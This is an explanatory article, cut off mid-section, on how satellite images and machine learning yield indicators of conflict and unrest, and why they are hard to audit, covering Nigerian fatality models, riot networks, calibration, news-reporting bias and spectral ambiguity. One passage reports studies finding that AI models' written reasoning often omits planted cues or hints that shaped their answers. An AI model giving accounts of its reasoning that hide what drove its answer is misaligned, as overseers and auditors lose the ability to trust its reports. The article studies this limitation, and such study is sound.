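# Machine-learned indicators of instability from satellite images: why they are hard to audit and how ground checks test them

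## How satellite images become indicators of instability

An indicator of instability is a number or a map class that analysts derive from satellite images and treat as a sign of current or future unrest, violence, displacement or economic collapse. It can be a map of burned settlements, a monthly count of buildings in a border town, or a score for how likely people are to die if fighting breaks out in a district. Governments and aid agencies want such indicators because surveys, censuses and news reports are scarce in many of the places they worry about. About half of the world's poorest countries have held no census in the past ten years, according to Hannah Druckenmiller, an economist who speaks in Caltech's *Measuring local well being from space*. Satellites still photograph those countries, and machine learning, meaning software that extracts statistical patterns from examples instead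 of following rules a programmer wrote, turns the pictures into numbers that officials can map.

### What a satellite records

A satellite image is a grid of pixels, each recording the light coming up from a square of ground in several wavelength bands. Landsat 8, an American satellite that has supplied free images since 2013, has eleven bands. Some match visible blue, green and red, while others lie in the infrared, including two thermal bands that respond to heat. Most of its pixels measure 30 metres on a side, roughly the area of two basketball courts, so a single pixel can average together a house's roof, its yard and the road outside.

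Raw brightness depends on sunlight as well as the ground, so analysts usually work with reflectance, the share of arriving light that a surface sends back. A surface's reflectances in each band make up its spectral signature. Green leaves absorb most red light but reflect much of the near-infrared light. Bare soil doesn't show this large difference, so software can tell a growing crop from an empty field by comparing red and near-infrared reflectance.

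In everyday use "resolution" means pixel size, but the number of bands and the time between passes matter too. Landsat 8 returns to each spot every 16 days. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels of 10 to 20 metres, and commercial operators sell images with pixels under a metre, though with fewer bands. Goodman, BenYishay and Runfola (2020), in *A convolutional neural network approach to predict non-permissive environments from moderate-resolution imagery*, point out that broken windows and burned cars are not visible at 30 metres. Towns and drought-stricken land are visible at that resolution.

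Correcting for clouds removes still more detail. Analysts commonly delete the cloudy pixels and average the rest over several months or a year. This produces a clear image, but a market that burned down in March shows only faintly in an average of the whole year.

### From pixels to a score

To build an indicator, a team needs satellite images that each have a label, which records an outcome such as "fatal" or "not fatal", or "riot" or "no riot". The team splits the labelled images into a training set, which the software uses to learn which patterns go with which label, and a test set, which the team uses to check how well the finished model does on images it wasn't trained on.

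The usual software for images is a convolutional neural network, or CNN. It contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights, some of which are arranged in filters, square grids a few pixels wide. The program slides a filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image matches the filter's pattern, such as a bright edge running north to south, so the sums form a map of where that pattern occurs. The program then shrinks the map by keeping one value for each small block and applies more filters to the smaller map. These later filters combine edges into shapes, and shapes into patterns that resemble a street plan or a patchwork of fields. The last layer converts the results into one number between 0 and 1 for each class.

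At first that number is useless. During training, the program compares it with the label, adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next batch of images, going through the whole training set dozens of times. Nobody specifies what to look for. If streets happen to go with riots in the training images, the weights will tend to change so that streets raise the number.

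The final number is the confidence score. A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance of being right only if someone has checked that about 80% of the cases with that score are real. The user also has to pick a threshold, such as 0.5, above which a score triggers an alarm.

### Conflict deaths in Nigeria, step by step

AidData, a research lab at the university William & Mary in Virginia, developed one of the better-documented systems with USAID, then the US government's foreign aid agency. Goodman and colleagues asked whether images of a place from one year could be used to predict whether a conflict event there the next year would kill anyone.

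The labels came from the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED), a database that records the date, coordinates and number of known deaths for incidents of political violence and protest around the world. ACLED suits the question because it includes incidents without deaths, which the main alternative, a database from Uppsala University, leaves out. Its weaknesses affect any model trained on it. A fatal event is labeled "non-fatal" if its deaths go unreported, and one pair of coordinates may stand for a clash that spread over a whole district.

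ACLED listed 1,673 events in Nigeria for 2015, 680 fatal and 993 non-fatal. The team took the usable Landsat 8 scenes of the country from 2014, removed the clouds and averaged the scenes into a single image. Around the site of each event, they cut out a square of 224 by 224 pixels, nearly 7 kilometres across, in ten bands. Each event was therefore represented by about half a million numbers and one label, fatal or non-fatal. They discarded non-fatal events until the two classes were equal in size, then trained on 85% of the remaining events and held back the other 15%.

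About 1,200 training events are far too few to train millions of weights from scratch, so the team started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million ordinary photographs of things like cars, dogs and cats. In this method, called transfer learning, filters for edges and textures learned from photographs are reused on landscapes, and only the later, more specialised weights need much change. Photographs have three colour bands, so the team widened the first layer to ten and set the starting weights for each added band to the average of the red, green and blue weights.

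The best network classified 80.9% of the held-back events correctly. The published rates for each class correspond to these counts, with 102 held-back events of each kind:

| | Scored as fatal | Scored as non-fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died | 81 | 21 |
| Nobody died | 18 | 84 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 81 of the network's 99, or 82%. Recall is the share of real cases that raise an alarm, here 81 of 102, or 79%. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the places screened. The team had evened out the numbers of fatal and non-fatal events, but about 41% of events in the full ACLED list were fatal. With the same error rates on the full list, precision would fall to about 75%, and it would fall much further if fatal events were rare.

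In a control run, networks trained on randomly shuffled labels reached only about 50% accuracy, which suggests that the original network had learned a real link between the images and the labels. But 80.9% was the highest accuracy among the 432 combinations of settings the team tried, and the lowest was 59.8%. The team used the same held-back events to choose the best combination and to measure its accuracy, which somewhat inflates the reported figure. With 204 events, chance alone could also shift that figure by about five points either way.

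The images come from 2014, but all the events, including those used for training, come from 2015, so nobody could have trained this network in January 2015. The test showed that images carry information about deaths a year later. A working forecast would have to train on one year's deaths and then predict the next year's, which the study did not try.

The same team returned to the question in *Spatiotemporal Prediction of Conflict Fatality Risk Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), training 720 networks on events from 2015, 2017 and 2019. They report a measure that does not depend on any one threshold, the AUC. Take one fatal and one non-fatal event at random: the AUC is the chance that the fatal one has the higher score. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being a plot of recall against the share of non-fatal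 events that raise a false alarm, as the threshold slides from 0 to 1.)

The networks' average AUC was above 75%, and their average accuracy was about 70%. For comparison, the team used a rule that ignored the images and predicted a death wherever a fatal event had happened nearby the year before. The rule never scored above 56%. It detected fatal events nearly as often as the networks did, but scored lower because it raised so many false alarms. In 2019, when more of the conflict took place in Nigeria's northwest, the networks' AUC dropped by about 10%. They had trained on events from that year, so the drop did not come from applying an old model to a new situation. The team links the drop to the changed geography and suggests that the networks needed more training data.

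The appendix shows how much the results depend on the threshold. In one run for 2015, a threshold of 0.5 caught 77.5% of fatal events and falsely flagged 22.3% of non-fatal ones. With the same network, a threshold of 0.3 caught 95.1% and falsely flagged 54.4%. Training cannot settle which threshold to use, because someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a fatal event.

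Both studies predict deaths at known conflict sites, not where conflict will break out. The training data contain no peaceful places, so the score means, in the team's phrase, the risk of a fatality "if conflict were to occur". Custer and Goodman (2020), in *A “new” type of data for development*, presented a map of the scores for Nigeria, running from green for low risk to red for high. A hurried reader could well take a red district for one where fighting is likely. The accuracy figure does not cover the whole map, because the team could measure accuracy only at places where an event had taken place.

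The 2024 paper offers some hints about what the networks picked up on. The median population around non-fatal sites was nearly three times that around fatal ones. Non-fatal areas were 40% urban on average, compared with 20% for fatal areas, which also had far more rain-fed cropland. A network that did little more than distinguish towns from dry farmland might reproduce a good part of these results.

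### Conditions that exist and events that may come

A present-state indicator describes something that exists now and a person could visit, such as an abandoned field or a burned village. *Near--Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2025) uses this kind of indicator, since a visitor could check whether a fire burned at the marked spot. A forecast indicator describes something that may happen later, such as a riot, so a visit today cannot confirm it.

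Someone can settle whether a particular field is abandoned by driving out or telephoning the village. Checking a forecast means waiting for the outcome, and even then one outcome is weak evidence. If a district with a 30% risk of riots stays calm, the forecast may still have been good. One has to collect many districts with a score of 30% and see whether roughly three in ten had riots. By then someone may have acted on the warning, sent mediators or police, and changed the outcome that was supposed to test it.

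The Nigerian scores are harder to check than an ordinary forecast because they are conditional on a conflict event occurring. They cannot be tested where no event follows, which is the case for most of the mapped area in most years.

In practice the two kinds are often used in sequence. The World Bank's *How AI and machine learning can predict and explain social risks* describes how staff used satellite images to derive monthly data on buildings in 56 towns in the borderlands of Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia. They used changes in buildings as a proxy for changes in population, and a second model then forecast how those figures would change. A surveyor could check the building data, but that would not show whether buildings track population, and any error in that assumption carries into the forecast.

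### How much shows from above

Any such indicator depends on the assumption that what it measures leaves a trace a satellite can record. *What Can Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning Measure?* (Proctor, Carleton and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of that assumption so far, with 115 standardised experiments that each tried to predict a different ground measurement from the same kind of high-resolution image. On average, the images predicted about half the variation in a measurement.

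R² is the measure behind "half the variation." It compares a model's squared errors with those from guessing the overall average everywhere. An R² of 0 means the model does no better than that guess, and 1 means it makes no errors. At 0.5, the squared errors are half as large, so the typical error is about 71% of the error from guessing the average. That is useful for comparing regions but is rather weak support for a decision about one particular village.

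The model predicted social conditions about as well as natural ones, with an R² of 0.55 for both female literacy and bird diversity. Literacy isn't visible in satellite images, so the model must predict it from things that correlate with it, such as roads, roofs and the layout of a town. *What labels work?*, a chapter in the guide to the image-processing method behind the experiments, explains which conditions the method can and cannot predict. It predicts maize yield well because large fields are visible and change with the season, and household wealth because richer places have bigger houses, paved roads and more vehicles. The model did hardly better than chance on buried pipelines, which leave nothing to detect. It also failed on bee diversity, because bees live at a scale far below the pixel and their link to visible vegetation varies from place to place.

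The chapter sorts the 115 measurements into ten groups, including agriculture, income, health and occupation. Conflict is not among them, so one can only argue by analogy about where it would fall. Burned buildings and empty fields resemble the maize. Grievances, rumours and an armed group's intentions are more like the pipelines, except that poverty, drought or crowding may accompany them in one region but not another.

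### Who uses such indicators, and what errors cost

Evidence of government use is patchy, and it mixes working systems with pilots and with forecasts that use no imagery. Most image-based systems shown to be in operation assess present conditions.

The clearest case is intelligence, where the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles imagery and mapping for the US military and intelligence services, runs Maven, a system that detects and identifies objects in images and video. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports that Maven had 20,000 active users in May 2025 and that the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, credited it with shortening the work of targeting. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, NGA also circulates reports produced without human involvement, labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), to readers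 who include military commanders and the president. Forecasting is further off. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists anticipating events before they happen as a goal of ASPEN, a five-year modernisation programme that began in 2023. A wrong detection can put the wrong building on a target list. A false warning diverts analysts and forces to a quiet place, and a missed one loses time that could have been spent preparing. Whitworth named targeting and warning as tasks where a human may need to double-check the model.

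The World Bank says its models already inform development projects in Africa. The building data from the Horn of Africa fed into the design of a programme for herders, and a model of violence in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo informs a stabilisation project that envisages releasing money in response to observed or predicted conflict. Satellite images are one of many inputs to this work. The bank lists public sentiment about land and mining, the price of sugar and the volume of copper exports among the factors most closely associated with changes in Congolese violence. *AI for Social Risk Forecasting and Explanation*, by Mahony, Vemuru and colleagues, reports accuracy of 63 to 76% for conflict and 70 to 74% for population change on data the models had not been trained on, and describes all of the models as proofs of concept. If money is released on the basis of such a prediction,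 an error can send it to a district that does not need it or delay it for one that does.

AidData intended its Nigerian map to help decide whether to send aid workers into dangerous areas. Custer and Goodman explain that overestimating the risk can leave communities without the help they need, while underestimating it can put staff in danger. They called the approach experimental and meant it to supplement reports from embassies and local organisations. Neither they nor the two Nigeria studies describe a case in which the map determined whether aid workers were sent.

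The use of machine learning for travel warnings has only reached the trial stage, and the trial used news data rather than satellite images. The US State Department engaged a University of Pennsylvania team to test whether news data could forecast its serious advisories. Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2024), in *Forecasting High-Level Travel Advisories with Machine Learning for Peace Data*, used reports from more than 300 news outlets and reached an AUC of 0.87 for individual months, six months ahead. New advisories are rare, and the trade-off between precision and recall is steep. In one setting, 85% of the alarms would be right, but the model would catch only about 20% of new advisories. With precision just under 80%, it would catch around half. False alarms can lead to needless spending and cause officials to stop listening, while a miss leaves the department to arrange travel or an evacuation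 with little notice. Researchers who trained a network on satellite images of riot sites have so far only suggested travel guidance as one application.

European governments use conflict forecasts to decide where to direct diplomacy and assistance. The European Commission uses its Global Conflict Risk Index to design prevention strategies, and Germany's Federal Foreign Office has a model called PREVIEW, according to Mapping Africa Transformations. EUISS, the EU's security studies institute, explains that the index opens an annual cycle that can end in mediation or economic support, so an error in the index can direct a year's attention to the wrong country. These forecasts have relied mainly on data other than satellite images. The German ministry's models drew chiefly on national figures collected at long and irregular intervals, which give little indication of which part of a country is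 in trouble. To improve the forecasts, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) worked on indicators from satellite images from March 2022 to December 2023, with the Sahel as its test region. DLR's *Anticipation of Conflicts using information from Satellites* describes the results as intended for conflict models at the armed forces' university in Munich.

Forecasting was the weaker half of the field in 2025, whatever the data source. In April of that year, the think tank SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* found that no AI system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints, but added that the technology was changing fast.

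## Why the conclusions are hard to audit

For a full audit of an indicator, someone outside the original team must be able to rerun the calculation, get the same number, and trace it to evidence, such as a feature in the image or a record of a past event. The people affected also need a specific claim they can dispute, such as "the market burned down in March", because a mayor can't argue with a bare score of 0.93 for her district. Several obstacles make such an audit difficult, and they are largely unrelated, so removing one often leaves the rest in place.

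A network that scores city neighbourhoods for riots is a useful test case because its developers tried to work out what it had learned. Warnke and Runfola (2025) describe it in *From Prediction to Explanation*, work that the US Department of Homeland Security helped to fund. For each riot or protest that ACLED had placed in a particular neighbourhood, they cut a square kilometre out of a satellite image from one to two days earlier, with pixels of 3 to 4 metres, and a comparison square from a different urban part of the same image. This gave them 32,548 squares in 24 countries, half of them riot or protest sites. The network correctly classified 89% of the squares held back from training.

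### Millions of weights and no stated rule

This network has about 11 million weights and takes in each square kilometre as roughly a quarter of a million numbers. The developers can print every weight, but nobody can point to the step at which the program computed that a neighbourhood resembled a riot site. The same weight can raise the final score for one image and lower it for another, because its effect depends on the values coming out of the layers before it.

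A linear model is much easier to question because it multiplies each input by one fixed number and adds up the results. *Explainable AI for Earth Observation* (Taskin, Aptoula and Ertürk, 2023) classes it as transparent because a person can trace a prediction back to those numbers. If the number for road surface is 0.4, a ten-percentage-point increase in road surface always adds 0.04 to the score, and a critic can object that this makes no sense.

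Warnke and Runfola fitted a readable model using the share of each square taken up by seven types of land use, including roads, open space and informal housing. It explained only about 10% of the variance in whether a square was a riot site. On standard assumptions about how the data are distributed, that corresponds to roughly 63% accuracy, against the network's 89%, so the readable model lost most of the network's predictive value. A better readable model may exist, since the land-use maps were only about 71% accurate and seven broad categories leave out most of the differences between streets.

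*Opening the Black-Box* (Höhl, Obadic and colleagues, 2024) found about 70 publications on machine learning for satellite and aerial images for every one on explaining the models. Most of the explanation methods it reviewed were developed for ordinary photographs, where a cat or a car fills the frame. One popular method produces a heat map of the pixels that most affected the score, which shows an analyst where to look but not how to interpret what is there.

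### Nothing to look for

When software marks a vehicle, an analyst can enlarge the image to check whether it is a truck or a shed, but she doesn't know what to look for when it marks a neighbourhood as riot-prone. Warnke and Runfola acknowledge that nobody knows which visible features should be associated with riots, or whether the same associations would hold in different parts of the world.

Warnke's dissertation, *Using Deep Learning and XAI to Understand Global Conflict* (2025), has since grouped the patterns that the network responds to and proposed some candidate indicators, including open gathering spaces near stadiums, markets and religious sites. The important cues were typically 30 to 40 metres across. These spaces are plausible indicators because people protest in squares, but that is weak evidence that the network is right when the opposite finding would also be plausible. In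 two images that researchers examined with an earlier riot network, a stadium counted towards "no riot". One could explain that too, since stadiums have fences and often stand well away from government buildings.

The network may also have learned little more than to tell city centres from outskirts. Protesters tend to gather in city centres, and the comparison squares came from elsewhere in the same image, so such a network could do quite well on this test. It might still be useful, but a ministry could get the same information from a street map.

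The class name is also misleading. Warnke and Runfola use "riot" as shorthand for both riots and protests, so a peaceful march counts as a riot. An official who sees "riot-prone" on a map probably won't think of peaceful marches.

### Events that no reporter covered

ACLED relies heavily on news reports, so the label "no riot" means only that no source ACLED used had reported one. An auditor tracing a score to evidence has to find out who was reporting from the places in the training data.

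Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets*, measured the gap by hiring seven freelance journalists in five countries to log every incident of political violence or unrest they heard about, whether or not anyone would publish it. In one month, the two journalists in Pakistan logged 184 events, of which an estimated 61 to 76% were missing from ACLED. The missing events included 59 to 83 deaths, equal to at least a third of the deaths ACLED recorded there in that period. Many of the missing events were in Balochistan, a remote province where, according to one of the journalists, strict army control and poor communications limit reporting. About two thirds of the events logged in Zimbabwe were missing from ACLED, as were between a third and a half of those in South Africa, but the journalists there logged only 31 and 19 events respectively.

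Some kinds of events are more likely to be missing than others. For Israel and the Palestinian territories, the same researchers combined three existing datasets with records from local media, campaign groups and government bodies. The existing datasets contained 72% of the fatal attacks but only 50% of the non-fatal ones, and almost none of the attacks with rocks. This matters for the Nigerian network, which Goodman and colleagues trained to tell fatal events from non-fatal ones. ACLED lists 680 fatal and 993 non-fatal events. If Nigerian reporting missed events at the same rates, there were actually about 940 fatal and 1,990 non-fatal events, and 32% of events were fatal rather than the 41% in ACLED.

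Missing events do more damage when the reason they are missing is linked to features visible in satellite images. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2015) compared international news with a military record of nearly all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. Attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to reach the news. The news data alone suggested that phone coverage increases violence, but the effect disappeared in the military data. Satellite images don't show phone coverage, but they do show the towns and roads that tend to come with it. A network trained on news-based labels may therefore partly learn to predict where phones work and reporters travel.

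Test accuracy won't reveal this, because the test labels have the same gaps. An unreported riot goes into the test set as "no riot", and a network that gives the place a low score is counted as correct. Accuracy by country doesn't help much either. Warnke and Runfola's network was right 94% of the time in Iran and 78% in Russia, though both governments restrict the press.

Parkinson (2023), in *Unreported Realities*, gives reasons to doubt that one can simply correct for the bias. She interviewed 15 journalists working in the Middle East and Africa and concluded that the bias changes with place and time and doesn't run in a predictable direction. A single multiplier therefore can't correct for it. Agence France-Presse, for example, stopped sending staff to rebel-held parts of Syria and stopped accepting freelance work from there, to discourage people from taking the risk. One freelancer could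 place an article on child marriage only after adding a thin connection to al-Qaeda.

Weidmann offers a partial test. A very deadly attack will reach the news with or without phone coverage, so if a pattern fades as one restricts the data to deadlier events, the reporting probably produced it. An auditor could apply this to a satellite indicator by checking whether it identifies places with severe events as well as it identifies places with minor ones. An auditor could also look for labels that don't come from the press. Shaver, Loomis and Jobe (2025), in *What Online Surveys Can Tell Us About Violence, Unrest, and Human Rights*, tried anonymous surveys in Bangladesh and Pakistan, with local journalists helping to verify the answers.

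### Images and models that outsiders cannot get

Anyone with enough computing power and time could try to repeat the Nigerian study, because Landsat images are free. The riot study is harder to repeat because its images belong to Planet Labs, a company that photographs most of the world's land every day. Warnke and Runfola obtained them through a NASA purchasing programme and can share them only with the company's permission. If they published the network's weights, an outsider could run the network on images bought elsewhere but could not retrain it to check the result.

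Contractors also have a commercial reason for secrecy, since the model is what they sell. Intelligence agencies classify their work. Someone cleared to read the conclusions in NGA's machine-generated reports may still have no access to the training data, and a researcher outside government has neither the clearance nor the data. Some of this secrecy is defensible. If an agency published exactly what its vehicle detector responds to, armed groups would learn how to hide vehicles from it.

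### What a score of 0.95 means

A score between 0 and 1 looks like a probability mostly because of the formula that produces it. The network computes one raw number for each class, *a* for "riot" and *b* for "no riot", and the score for "riot" is 1/(1 + e^(b−a)). Whenever *a* exceeds *b* by 3, the score is 0.95, regardless of how often such cases turned out to be riots.

Training tends to make the scores too extreme. The usual penalty for an image is the negative logarithm of the score given to its correct class. This penalty falls from 0.22 at a score of 0.8 to 0.01 at 0.99, so the program keeps widening the gap between *a* and *b* for images it already classifies correctly. On new images the gaps stay wide, but more of the answers are wrong. Warnke and Runfola note that their scores do not represent true class probabilities and lean towards high values. They use the scores only to compare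 two versions of the same image.

Researchers call a model calibrated if its scores match the share of cases that turn out to be real. To check this, they sort test cases by score and count how many are real at each score. The table does this for an invented test set of 1,000 riot sites and 1,000 other sites. The last column shows the same network's results when other sites are ten times as common as riot sites, which is closer to what a user would face screening a whole city.

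| Average score | Riot sites | Other sites | Share that are riot sites | Share if other sites are ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 700 | 100 | 88% | 41% |
| 0.75 | 150 | 100 | 60% | 13% |
| 0.25 | 100 | 150 | 40% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 650 | 7% | 1% |

The network is overconfident even on its own test set, where predictions with a score of 0.95 are right 88% of the time. The change in base rate between training and real use distorts the scores much more. Both the Nigerian network and the riot network were trained on equal numbers of each class, so their scores should not be read as probabilities for a real city or district.

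Recalibrating the scores is simple. Researchers collect fresh cases in realistic proportions, measure the share of riots at each score and adjust the scores to match. But the fresh cases need labels, and if these also come from the news, a calibrated score of 0.95 will mean a 95% chance that somebody reports a riot, which is different from the chance that one happens.

The person who decides rarely sees the score, even when it is well calibrated. A threshold converts the score into a class, which a map then shows as a colour. Warnke and Runfola give an example in which covering part of an image lowers the score for "no riot" from 0.99 to 0.71. The class stays the same, so a user who sees only the class would not know that the network's confidence had dropped sharply. The user usually doesn't see the threshold either, even though a different choice can more than double the false alarms, as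 it did in the Nigerian case.

### Secrecy, expertise and scale

Jenna Burrell's widely used paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) identifies three reasons algorithms are opaque: companies and states keep them secret, the people affected lack technical skill, and the models themselves are large and complex. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one does nothing for the others.

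A ministry can overcome secrecy by writing into the contract that the supplier must hand over the model, the images and the labels. Where there is a real security reason to keep them from the public, an inspector with clearance can examine them. Access alone is not enough for an official who doesn't know what a threshold is. He also needs training or a colleague who can explain the technical terms. Research on explaining these models has so far done little to help him. Höhl and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that this research pays too little attention to anyone except developers.

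Even a trained expert with full access to the network can't interpret its 11 million weights. For this kind of opacity, Burrell discusses using simpler models and keeping machine learning out of some critical decisions. Another option is to test the network's answers without examining how it produces them, though people disagree about whether good test results can replace an explanation.

Two of the obstacles don't fit her scheme very well. Even if a model were fully public and experts examined it, its training record would still be missing much of Balochistan, and "riot-prone" would still have no agreed appearance. Nobody has this information to disclose, so either someone has to collect it or the user has to accept a narrower claim.

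The network's output includes information about uncertainty, but someone removes it before the result reaches the decision-maker. This is by far the easiest problem to fix, by sending the score along with the colour and stating the threshold, the base rate in the test and the errors at that threshold.

### Reasons given in words

Long before machine learning, photo interpreters had a way to explain their identifications. They used keys, which are reference books that describe the size, shape, shadow, tone, texture and usual surroundings of each type of object as seen from above. Some keys work by elimination, with the interpreter choosing between two descriptions, then between two more, until one type of object is left. A colleague can follow the same steps and point out where she would have chosen differently.

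In October 1962, American interpreters studying photographs of a field in Cuba measured long, canvas-covered objects at roughly 20 metres each and matched them to what they already knew about a Soviet medium-range missile. Someone else could check every part of that argument, for instance by measuring the objects again or looking for something else of that length.

One objection is that human interpreters are hard to audit too. An experienced interpreter often recognises a site at a glance and finds the reasons afterwards. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked why. The reasons in an interpreter's report may likewise have little to do with how she reached her conclusion.

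That is true, but it matters less than it seems to. A stated reason can be a false account of how someone reached a judgement and still be a good argument for it, or a bad one that others can knock down. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, showed the UN Security Council satellite images of an Iraqi munitions depot and pointed to trucks that analysts had identified as chemical decontamination vehicles. Nine days later Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, replied that the images had been taken weeks apart and that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. He didn't need to know what had gone on in the analysts' heads. The reasons were on the table, and he could say why they were weak. (It didn't stop the invasion, so being able to contest a reading is no guarantee that anyone will listen.)

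Vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text, also seem able to explain their assessments. If a model is asked whether a neighbourhood is at risk of unrest, its answer might list dense housing, narrow streets and a large open square. An auditor can check whether the square is there, but it is harder to tell whether it affected the answer, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Large (Vision) Language Models*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) planted misleading cues in the images or the accompanying text and found that the models' written reasoning rarely mentioned subtle cues in the images, even when the models were built for step-by-step reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar problem with text alone. When Claude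 3.7 Sonnet used a planted hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Neither study used satellite images, and newer models may do better.

For a single disputed neighbourhood, a checkable reason is useful even if it isn't what produced the model's answer. But a ministry that runs the model on ten thousand neighbourhoods needs to know what drives the answers in all the cases nobody will look at. A model trained on news reports might identify central Cairo from its street plan and base its answer on coverage of protests there, while citing only visible features such as housing density. One way to test for this is to edit the recognisable landmarks out of the image, leave the housing and streets unchanged, and run the model again. If the estimated risk falls sharply although every stated reason still applies, those reasons did not produce the original estimate.

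## How places that look alike mislead the algorithm

A model scores fields or neighbourhoods from the light a satellite records, and places in very different circumstances can produce the same readings. An analyst who knows a district may realise that its fields are bare because it is February. A model trained elsewhere may misclassify those fields as a sign of instability unless its developers built in information about the local seasons, and its confidence score may not reflect the error.

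### Why a spectral signature is not unique

Many surfaces share a spectral signature, at least to the precision that a satellite with four or ten bands can measure. A dirt yard and a ploughed field may consist of the same soil, and a blue metal roof can closely match a swimming pool in the visible bands.

One surface can also have many signatures. Soil darkens when wet, so a field looks different the day after rain. A maize field goes from brown to green to yellow within a few months. When the sun is low, trees and walls cast longer shadows, which darken the pixels they fall on. Haze scatters extra light, mostly blue, into the sensor. Two fields with the same crop and history can differ because one lies on red clay and the other on pale sand. Mixed pixels at the edge of a field have a signature that matches neither the crop nor the bare ground.

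Even a change of satellite alters the pixel values. Planet, the company whose images the riot network used, lists the red band as 590 to 670 nanometres (billionths of a metre) on its older Dove Classic satellites and 650 to 680 on its newer SuperDoves. The older band includes orange light, which green leaves reflect more strongly than deep red, so it gives a higher "red" value for the same crop on the same day. If most riot images came from one type of satellite and most comparison images from the other, a network could score well just by telling the satellites apart. Warnke and Runfola avoided this by cutting each riot square and its comparison square from the same image.

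### Measuring how alike two fields look

A common measure of spectral similarity is the spectral angle. Analysts treat a surface's reflectances as coordinates, which define an arrow, and calculate the angle θ between the arrows for two surfaces:

cos θ = a·b / (|a||b|)

The dot product a·b is the sum of the products of the two surfaces' reflectances in each band. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared reflectances in a. An angle of 0° means the two surfaces reflect the bands in identical proportions. Halving every reflectance of one surface does not change the angle. This is useful when one field lies in weaker sunlight, but the angle also ignores real differences in overall brightness.

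The most widely used measure of greenness is the normalised difference vegetation index, which needs only the near-infrared (NIR) and red bands:

NDVI = (NIR − red) / (NIR + red)

It runs from −1 to 1. Bare soil usually scores around 0.1 to 0.2 and a dense green crop around 0.8. The table shows both measures for three invented fields.

| Invented field | Blue | Green | Red | NIR | NDVI | Angle from the abandoned field |
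|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0° |
| Seasonal fallow | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.8° |
| Irrigated crop | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 30° |

For the abandoned and fallow fields, the dot product a·b is 0.1100 and the vector lengths are 0.3189 and 0.3450, so the cosine is 0.9999 and the angle is about 0.8°. Any reasonable method will pick out the irrigated crop, but hardly any will separate the other two fields, because the difference between them is whether a farmer intends to come back.

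Even light haze makes the abandoned and fallow fields harder to tell apart. Suppose it adds 0.03 to the abandoned field's blue reflectance, 0.02 to its green and 0.01 to its red. The field's signature would move 5.4° from its clear-day position, about seven times the 0.8° that separates it from the fallow field. A cutoff loose enough to match the abandoned field through haze would also match the fallow one. Atmospheric correction helps, but it would have to remove nearly all of the haze before a 0.8° difference could distinguish the two fields.

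A convolutional network can detect texture and surroundings as well as the colour of individual pixels. For example, it can pick up shrubs spreading across old furrows or a silted-up irrigation channel. These are real signs of abandonment, but they take one or more seasons to appear, and a government that wants early warning would like to know sooner.

### Ten models with the same mistake

*Ten Architectures, One Error* (Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more bands or a better model would resolve such cases, using Salinas, a widely used image of Californian farmland. The image is hyperspectral, meaning that it divides light into many narrow bands, here 204. Its pixels are 3.7 metres across, and its labels cover 16 types of land. The ten classifiers ranged from long-established statistical methods to convolutional networks and a transformer, the type of network behind modern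 language models. The team kept training and test areas apart to prevent spatial leakage, in which a model scores well because it has trained on the test pixels' neighbours.

The ten models differed a good deal in overall quality, but in one run they all misclassified the same 1,779 pixels. In 83% of their answers on those pixels, they chose class 15 ("vineyard, untrained" in the dataset's public key) where the label was class 8 ("grapes, untrained"), so they were confusing one sort of vine with another. They rarely made the opposite mistake. When the team repeated the training five times, every model misclassified the same 1,156 pixels every time.

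Models with quite different designs can make the same mistake when the images are ambiguous. If an agency buys three models and all three mark the same villages as abandoned, their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than three independent witnesses would provide.

Faghih and colleagues conclude that the limit is spectral and that none of the ten designs overcomes it, but their results suggest that labels matter too. They measured F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high, and averaged it over the classes. The ten models averaged 0.78 on areas separated from the training data, but 0.93 when they could train on an equal number of pixels scattered through the same fields. Leakage inflates the second figure, but labels from a few metres away still seem to clear up many of the errors. The whole scene is less than two kilometres long, and a model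 used in another country would be much farther from its training labels.

### When the images change and when their meaning changes

A model moved to a new region can fail in two ways that need different fixes. Let x be an image and y the true condition on the ground. P(x) describes how often each kind of image occurs. P(y|x) is the probability of a condition given the image, such as the chance that a field is abandoned given that it looks bare. In training, the model in effect estimates P(y|x) from the images and labels of its original region.

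If P(x), the distribution of input images, shifts, the model receives images unlike those it was trained on. They may show unfamiliar crops or different roofing materials, or come from another season or sensor. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Engineers can often detect it without labels by comparing the new images with the training images, and training on a wider range of images can help.

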